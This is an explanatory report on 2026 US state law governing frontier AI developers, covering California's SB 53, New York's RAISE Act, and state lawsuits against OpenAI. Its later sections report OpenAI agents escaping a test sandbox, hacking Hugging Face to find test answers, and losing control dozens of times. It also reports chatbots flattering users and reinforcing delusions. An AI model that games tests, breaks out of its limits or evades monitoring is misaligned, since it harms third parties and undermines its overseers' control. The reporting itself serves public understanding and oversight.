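A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the danger, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using models internally. The statute does not set a minimum standard for any topic. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one and comply with its own description. It can weaken the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

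When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Some duties apply before any release. Under SB 53, a large developer must send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that handles disasters, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These confidential summaries may be the most valuable part of the law, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about models that a company uses but does not sell.

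All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to model weights without permission, or steals or alters them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
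- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

The last kind of incident does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027.

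### Whistleblowers, fines and the attorney general

Frontier developers may not punish or contractually silence an employee who reports a danger to the public from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

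SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this narrowing to late amendments. SB 1047 would have protected some contractors as well.

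Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The legislature cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones that ignore their duties face no fine under it. The clause does not mention injunctions, and nothing else in SB 53 lets the state stop a release. The attorney general might seek an injunction under California's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

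### The RAISE Act that New York passed and the one it kept

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could seek an injunction as well as fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

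The coverage differed too. The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever their revenue, so it could have reached a well-funded start-up with few sales. It also covered some cheaper models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature replace much of it. New York governors often sign bills this way, with an agreement on "chapter amendments" for the next session. Legislators introduced the amendments on 6 January and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so on paper New York had the strictest frontier AI law in the country for about a week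 in March, until the amendments postponed the start to January 2027.

The amended RAISE Act (official text, New York State Senate) adopts California's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The amendments removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the provision for injunctions and the rules on test records, and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that a few important differences from California's law remain.

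Several of them make New York's version stricter:

- Developers have 72 hours, not 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.
- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will run the law, and large developers will pay its costs.
- Large developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement with the office that names their main owners.
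- The office can write rules, and may consider further reporting requirements.

New York's rule-making power could matter most, because the office that holds it could tighten reporting requirements without a new statute. California's Office of Emergency Services can do little more than accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's. New York can also accept federal rules, but would still require copies of the reports. The RAISE Act also lacks whistleblower protection, which legislators removed from an early version of the bill.

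### Why New York moved towards California

Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, although courts apply similar ones in ordinary negligence cases. California's law avoids this problem by not requiring any level of safety.

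Industry pressure also played a part. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the bill's sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, complained that large technology firms had spent millions of dollars on lobbying. Hochul reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators accepted California's text, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The White House had also just ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

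CSIS suggests another explanation, a "lock-in effect" in which New York's and Massachusetts's bills quickly became more like the less controversial SB 53 once it was law. I think this only partly accounts for New York's changes, since the governor's bargaining position was decisive there, but it helps to explain why she chose California's text. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

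### What the maximum fine is worth

A fine deters a company only if it is large compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. The table shows each maximum fine as a share of annual revenue for two companies, one at the threshold of the "large" category and one with a hundred times the revenue.

| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
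| $1 million (SB 53; first violation under amended RAISE) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 million (later violations under amended RAISE) | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| $10 million (first violation under RAISE as passed) | 2% | 0.02% |
| $30 million (later violations under RAISE as passed) | 6% | 0.06% |

The smaller company takes in $1 million in about 17 hours, and the larger one in about ten minutes. Suppose the larger company could finish a risk assessment by delaying a release for one day. It takes in about $137 million a day, so if the delay cost 1 percent of that, the company would lose more than the maximum fine. Even this comparison assumes that the attorney general is certain to find the violation, sue and win the full amount.

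The larger company would have to commit 500 violations in a year, each drawing the maximum fine under SB 53, for the fines to reach 1 percent of its annual revenue. New York's penalty for not filing the ownership statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the fees the company owes. Even the fines in the original RAISE Act would have been small for a company of that size. It would have had more reason to fear an injunction, which the original act also allowed, but New York removed that provision.

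The lawsuit may deter a company more than the fine, because the company might have to hand over internal safety documents and explain in public why it broke a commitment it wrote itself.

### The first eleven months

The little evidence so far of the laws' effects comes from California, because RAISE doesn't take effect until January 2027. The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. The law added the possibility of accusing a company of breaking it.

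In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's argument that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and had not done so. SB 53 turns this from a complaint about a broken promise into an alleged legal violation, because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A court would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework committed it to. No fine under the law had become public by early December.

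The number of incidents that companies have reported is not public either, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January. The best-known AI incident of the year came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported.

The definitions explain why. Nobody reported deaths, injuries or anything like a billion dollars in damage, which rules out three of the four categories. The fourth, deception of the developer, counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that OpenAI was running an internal evaluation at the time. Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article, lists other incidents that SB 53 did not cover. They include cases in which models at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access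 to outside organisations' systems, and a previously undisclosed attack in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

The original RAISE Act would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack, the first serious case, but New York replaced the act's definition of a safety incident with California's. The original definition covered the critical failure of technical controls and a model acting on its own without a user's request, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company seems to fit.

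Wiener now thinks that California should have kept his original approach, according to Pho. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, also asked the state to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help OpenAI stay ahead by hindering competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* noted that the request came 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

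On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack, saying that its products lack adequate safeguards, according to Holtzclaw's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). About two weeks later, he and a state senator introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

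### Other states' bills

CSIS compared six state bills on frontier AI. Their main differences, and what has become of them, are these:

| Bill | Outcome | Outside evaluation | Deadline for ordinary incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Required | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose whether used | 15 days |
| New York RAISE, as amended | In force from January 2027 | Disclose whether used | 72 hours |
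| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Required | 15 days |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Not enacted | Required | Left to the developer |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Not enacted | Disclose whether used | 15 days |

Massachusetts's bill closely resembles SB 53. Michigan's bill would also cover some cheaper models. In June, CSIS judged that the Michigan bill was not close to approval. Neither bill had become law by 22 October, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier laws.

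Illinois kept the outside evaluation that California and New York dropped, which suggests that stricter bills can sometimes pass. Its law also requires evaluators to report a developer's failures to comply, and evaluators can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this will discourage the small groups of independent researchers who do such work. If it does, developers will have fewer evaluators to choose from, and Illinois's requirement will be harder to meet. Virginia and Connecticut have enacted laws that instead rely on independent organisations to verify AI systems.

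No state has enacted a lasting ban on releasing a model that is too dangerous. CSIS cites Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its ability to find security flaws. No authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold it, and another company might have decided differently.

### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Supporters of SB 53 include groups that usually oppose regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that reporting requirements let the state base rules on demonstrated risks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, similarly argues that governments should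 first require companies to reveal what they know, since they may entrench bad rules by acting too early or may act too late if they wait.

The critics' best evidence comes from SB 53's own findings, which state that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks as an industry best practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Astra complaint fits that description, since it came from a watchdog group. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

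But the voluntary system had gaps. According to a 2025 Future of Life Institute index, which CSIS cites, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A legal duty to publish assessments could change a good deal for the other four. It changes less for companies that already published them, though they can no longer quietly stop.

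The main uncertainty is how companies respond once their promises are enforceable. The attorney general can sue over a precise commitment but not a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer would recommend vague ones. The rule that companies must publicly justify changes discourages this, as does New York's requirement for detail. Comparing each company's framework from before 2026 with its current one would most directly test whether commitments have become vaguer. Until someone does that, the fairest judgment is probably that SB 53 gives California real but weak influence over developers, and that the confidential reports it requires on internal use are more valuable than the documents on company websites.

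If courts apply the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling to AI, SB 53's requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk would be the provision most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, and the incident reporting requirement would be much less vulnerable.

Congress could override both laws, and a draft federal bill would impose similar disclosure rules while blocking state laws about AI development for three years. The federal government may also be able to limit California's law without a statute, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. An agency that buys AI could therefore write secrecy terms into its contract and exempt that developer from some of SB 53's disclosure duties.

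## Consumer-protection suits against OpenAI by Florida, Texas and other states

A state with no frontier AI law can still sue a developer under its consumer-protection statute. Ten states sued OpenAI this way between June and October 2026, starting with Florida, followed by eight states on a single day and then Texas. Several asked for more than any frontier statute in force requires, including a court order against developing new models without outside safeguards.

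### How a consumer-protection suit works

These statutes mainly forbid deceptive and unfair business conduct. The wording varies between states, but Florida's tests are fairly typical. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the state supreme court, which defines a deceptive act as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Because "likely" is enough, the state does not have to find a parent who believed a particular advertisement. Leaving out something that a reasonable customer would need to know can also be deceptive.

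To prove that an act was unfair, the state must show that it caused substantial injury, that its benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the injury, and that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. The state does not have to show that the company made a false statement. Suppose a chatbot teaches a 12-year-old how to hide an eating disorder. If the company had advertised the product as safe for children, the attorney general could call the advertisement deceptive. Even if the company had said nothing, the attorney general could argue that offering the product without checking ages was unfair. The company would probably reply that millions of people benefit from easy access and that parents could have stepped in.

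Neither test mentions technology. Florida's statute covers anyone who advertises, offers or provides a good or service, and it predates ChatGPT by decades. An attorney general can also use other laws to show that a practice is unfair. Florida argues that OpenAI breaks federal children's privacy rules by collecting data from under-13s without their parents' verified consent, which it says makes the practice unfair under state law. Florida expressly brings no federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

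An attorney general normally investigates before suing and can use an investigative subpoena to demand internal emails and test results, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to sue first. The company can ask a judge to narrow the demand. For a sense of scale, in October the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Iowa led that group and was among the eight states that sued ten weeks later.

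If the state wins, the court can impose a penalty for each violation and issue an injunction. In Florida the penalty is up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. An injunction can order the company to withdraw a claim, add a warning or change the product. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose further fines until it complies.

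### Florida's suit

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued on 1 June 2026 in Highlands County, in the middle of the state. Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* presents it as the first such suit by any state. The defendants are five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit foundation, and Sam Altman. Florida's claim to jurisdiction over them rests on ChatGPT's millions of users there. The ten counts are:

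- four under the consumer statute, for unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and for collecting children's data
- negligence and gross negligence
- two product-liability claims, for defective design and for failure to warn
- fraudulent misrepresentation, against the company but not Altman
- public nuisance

The deception case relies heavily on OpenAI's own marketing. In a post, the company told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". One advertising campaign showed ChatGPT helping a family run a 2,000-acre farm and did not mention that it makes mistakes. To counter these claims, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites a study that found errors in about 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news. It also cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long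 conversations with ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*.

The claim about teenagers looks stronger than the one about experts. Companies can usually defend a vague boast by arguing that no reasonable customer takes it literally. A statement that a product keeps teenagers safe by default is more specific, and a jury can compare it with chat logs and what OpenAI's staff were telling managers.

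To hold Altman personally liable, Florida has to show that he took part in the conduct, not just that he ran the company. It alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review. A personal penalty could influence release decisions more than a fine on the company, unless OpenAI reimbursed him. Florida prosecutors are separately conducting a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

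### The request to stop new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent safeguards, according to *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI would also have to stop calling ChatGPT safe, accurate or reliable. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that the state wants minors barred from ChatGPT altogether. These requests go much further than the June complaint, which sought money, an end to misleading claims and limits on collecting children's data.

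Three days before Uthmeier's request, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models. On the day of the request, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. Uthmeier said that Altman could join the request if he was serious about slowing down. OpenAI replied that it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Under Uthmeier's proposal, OpenAI could not decide alone when to end the pause.

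News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling by early December. A judge considering a pretrial order normally asks whether the state is likely to win and whether serious harm would occur before trial. OpenAI's pause, while it lasted, made such harm harder to prove.

### Eight suits on one day

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Their shared argument, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), is that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable in order to win users' trust and then abused that trust, by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Zweifel-Keegan treats Arizona's five theories as a guide to the suits that rely only on consumer law:

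1. OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app-store ratings (deception).
2. It hid design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and a humanlike manner (deception by omission).
3. It offered a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age checks or testing (unfairness).
4. It offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice (unfairness).
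5. It failed to secure its testing environments, and hid from consumers the hacking that followed (deception).

The fifth theory is a consumer claim based on a laboratory failure. Because the victim of the July attack was another company, Hugging Face, Arizona argues that OpenAI misled its own customers about how carefully it tests its models. This is the only one of the five theories that deals directly with frontier risk, and it is probably the hardest to prove. The state may have to show that a reasonable person choosing a chatbot cares how its maker tests models that are not yet on sale.

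The other states adapted the case to their own laws. Arkansas added claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design, as well as a claim under a state law on children's privacy. Montana used its privacy statute, which restricts features that prolong a minor's use of a service without consent. Iowa emphasised harm to older people, which can trigger higher penalties under its law. Idaho went furthest, blaming OpenAI in its complaint for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

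Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court would find that order hard to enforce, because an injunction must be clear enough for a judge to recognise a breach, and researchers have no agreed test for alignment with human values.

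### Why the states filed separately, and why most are Republican

The attorneys general sued separately because they wanted local juries. A joint case tends to end in a joint settlement, while an Iowa jury would hear about Iowa families under Iowa law. In a recent example, New Mexico took Meta to trial and won $375 million in penalties. Separate suits also put more pressure on OpenAI, which has to defend itself in eight courts, and a large verdict in one state would make it more expensive to settle with the others. However, each state must prove its own case, and judges could issue conflicting orders. So far the states have saved some effort by using the same chat logs and whistleblower accounts.

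Kris Mayes of Arizona is the only Democrat among the eight. Uthmeier and Ken Paxton, Texas's attorney general, are Republicans, as were all 15 attorneys general behind the August demand. Zweifel-Keegan sees this as part of a trend of Republican attorneys general suing technology platforms, especially over harm to children.

Some of the likely reasons are political. Protecting children is a popular cause with Republican voters, and suing under an old consumer law lets a Republican official act against an AI company without supporting the new state AI rules that the White House opposes. Six of the eight states, including Arizona, were also due to elect an attorney general on 3 November.

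But the pattern probably reflects who joined this effort more than a partisan divide. New York, whose attorney general is a Democrat, leads a group of 42 states investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy, according to Platformer. California's Democratic attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Democratic legislators in California and New York had also passed frontier AI statutes for their attorneys general to enforce, and none of the eight states had one.

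### Texas

Paxton sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October in Collin County. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the SCOPE Act, a state law on children's online safety. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each violation of the deceptive-practices law and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. It also asks the court to bar OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved independent evaluator has reviewed the model's safeguards and approved its release.

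A court worried about one state regulating the rest of the country would be more likely to accept Texas's request than Florida's. OpenAI could comply with Texas's by withholding a new model from that state, whereas Florida's ban on development would affect the models OpenAI offers everywhere. Texas's request would still give a court-approved evaluator a veto that no frontier statute provides, though only over one company.

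The suit has a political side. Paxton was running for the U.S. Senate with money from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. Texas has taken no action against Musk over Grok's sexual deepfakes, which California is investigating. OpenAI could use this to question Paxton's motives, but that would not make the allegations false. Paxton had also sued many companies that don't compete with Musk's AI business. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) lists suits against Netflix and WhatsApp in May alone. Paxton's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide how hard to press the case.

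Ashley Keller, a private attorney, is also on the legal team in both the Texas and Florida cases, and both complaints accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". Hiring the same private firm gives states some of the expertise their own offices lack, and it explains how their suits can look so alike.

### What the penalties could come to

A single penalty of at most $10,000 would be trivial for OpenAI, which Texas says is worth more than $1.4 trillion, but the total depends on what the court counts as one violation. Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. The table is based on assumed figures of 2 million Florida accounts, including 20,000 belonging to children under 13, and 50 misleading advertisements.

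| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading advertisement | 50 | $500,000 |
| Each account of a child under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| Each Florida account | 2,000,000 | $20 billion |

The same conduct could therefore cost OpenAI less than a single maximum fine under California's SB 53, or 20,000 times as much. A state will argue that each account counts as a separate violation, and the company will argue that one advertisement is one act however many people see it.

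Courts seldom award the largest possible penalty, and even a large award can fall far below it, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, which the eight states are using as a template. A jury found that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. The $375 million penalty equals 75,000 violations at the $5,000 maximum in New Mexico's statute. If the jury had imposed the maximum for each of, say, 500,000 accounts in a state of about two million people, the penalty would have been $2.5 billion, nearly seven times as much. In August a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million.

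The gap has several causes. The state has to prove that violations were wilful, and a judge or jury can set a lower amount for each violation. The Constitution forbids grossly disproportionate fines. Most of these cases also settle, because states want product changes and reliable payment sooner than an appeal would allow. In August, Meta settled with nearly every state, ending a separate trial over social media addiction. The settlement was worth up to $18 billion, according to Fortune, and included stronger protections for children. Split equally among 45 states, that would be $400 million each, close to what the New Mexico jury awarded.

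*8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, counts about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI and argues that bankruptcy is now a realistic possibility. That seems premature, since no court has ruled against the company in any of the state cases. But the possibility gives each attorney general another reason to prefer a settlement, because a bankrupt company would pay its creditors only part of what it owed.

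### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI denies that it neglected safety. In June it pointed to its age-prediction tool and parental controls. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. After the October suits, it said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Meta had urged its competitors to adopt the measures it accepted in its settlement.

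Platformer expects OpenAI to argue in court that the people who were harmed had been in crisis long before they used ChatGPT, and to raise the free-speech defence that Meta tried. The new version of ChatGPT for teenagers could also help OpenAI. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, and all of the states' allegations may date from before August, so OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem. It could still face penalties for what happened earlier. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, found that some of the version's protections did not work as intended.

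OpenAI's changes are the clearest sign so far of what the suits might achieve, but it is hard to know how much the suits contributed to them. The company launched the teenage version two months after Florida sued, but the launch also followed many private lawsuits and bad publicity.

### Can consumer law govern how a company trains a model?

The strongest objection to the states' boldest requests comes from the wording of the statutes. Florida's statute covers "trade or commerce", defined as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services, which does not include training a model in a data centre. The injury test raises a similar problem, because a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use has not injured any customer, unless it escapes and attacks someone.

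Florida's complaint lists "designing, offering, and maintaining" a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice. If selling a badly tested model is unfair, a judge could order proper testing before the next sale, and might reasonably require an outsider to check it. A court's order can also cover somewhat more than the violation it found, to prevent another. This reasoning supports a condition on release, as Texas requests, much better than a ban on development.

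A ban on development would need a stronger link between training and harm to Floridians. Florida could argue that internal models are themselves dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but that complaint would be more about an attack on computer systems than about a bad purchase. Public nuisance law fits that argument better, and Florida's suit includes a nuisance count. A judge might also hesitate to supervise AI research under a statute written with dishonest sellers in mind, since state legislatures have considered similar powers and mostly declined to create them.

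### A company that promises less

A deception claim is easier to bring against a company that makes many public statements about safety than against one that makes none, even if the second company's product is more dangerous. Florida, for example, cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as an assurance it alleges was false. OpenAI could easily weaken future claims by deleting such statements and putting a prominent warning on every advertisement. If a court ordered only that OpenAI stop misleading people, the company could comply without changing the model.

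Two rules limit how much a company can protect itself by saying less about safety. Hiding a known danger can be deceptive even when a company makes no promises, so a company that makes fewer safety claims may have to disclose more about risk. Unfairness does not depend on what the company said, so Arizona's claims about age checks and testing could change the product more than its claims about advertising. Unfairness claims are harder to win, because the state has to prove that the injury was substantial and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

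SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes it harder for them to say nothing about safety. In principle, another state could treat a broken promise in that framework as a deceptive statement to its own residents. That state would have to persuade a court that a reasonable consumer relies on such documents, but few people read one before opening a ChatGPT account.

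## California's suit over AI agents that escaped testing

The ten states that sued OpenAI between June and October 2026 relied mainly on harm to ChatGPT users. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what its AI agents did during internal tests that involved no customers. These agents are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. If Bonta wins, a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI develops a model, whether or not the model goes on sale.

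### The attack on Hugging Face

California and OpenAI agree on the outline of events. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the models away from the outside world. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI said they had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, KQED reported. The agents were trying to cheat and succeeded, according to a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

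According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part in the incident over about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented (City & State PA, 2026), while Attorney General Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable". Much of the case depends on which description a judge accepts, because OpenAI has a better defence if nobody could have expected the harm.

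### From a letter to a lawsuit

On 3 August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 15 attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. They told the company to keep everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion of Hugging Face", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A preservation letter is not a court order, but if a company destroys records after learning that someone may sue, a judge can penalise it or let the jury assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. The attorneys general also pressed OpenAI to halt certain cybersecurity testing, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*, but a letter could not force the company to do so.

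The count may be off by one, since Park's *15 Republican State Attorneys General Issue Preservation Demand to OpenAI* lists 15 states besides Iowa, which led the group. Seven of those 16 states went on to sue OpenAI in October, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

California did not sign. Bonta's own investigation became public in early September, when he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, relaying a Politico report). Around 1 October he issued a subpoena covering cybersecurity incidents and the risks of OpenAI's models (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026).

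Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but that would have gotten him more information at best. A lawsuit also lets his lawyers question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask for a court order at the end. His 2025 agreement with OpenAI left him free to sue. Delaware had already served a subpoena on OpenAI.

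### What California alleges

Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and kept testing them despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. He also objects that OpenAI deliberately removes protections from its models during experiments. OpenAI could respond that testers learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses to try.

The allegations about monitoring look stronger. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left the sandbox and were using other people's computing resources. OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

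The state alleges similar attacks on other targets, including databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. In one case, agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta told reporters that these incidents involved "access to third-party networks and websites". Some exposed personal information such as employee records, according to Mills's account of the allegations.

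It is hard to judge how serious the incidents were, because "loss of control" might cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that stole medical records. Bonta complains that OpenAI withheld the details he would need to evaluate them, and Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that The Guardian's report did not say what the incidents were. Still, without the lawsuit the public would probably not have learned the figure, because companies' incident reports under SB 53 are confidential.

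### Why the case rests on two older laws

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance provisions of its 1872 Civil Code. The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each adjective is a separate ground for suit. Under "unlawful", the attorney general can treat a breach of almost any other statute as a breach of this one. "Unfair" conduct need not break another law, although California courts disagree about how to define it. "Fraudulent" conduct is conduct likely to deceive the public, much like deception under Florida's law, and OpenAI's assurances about its testing are relevant to this ground.

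This wording suits a laboratory better than that of Florida's consumer statute, which covers the advertising and supply of goods and services. A judge could easily treat testing a model as one of OpenAI's business practices, even though it is not a sale.

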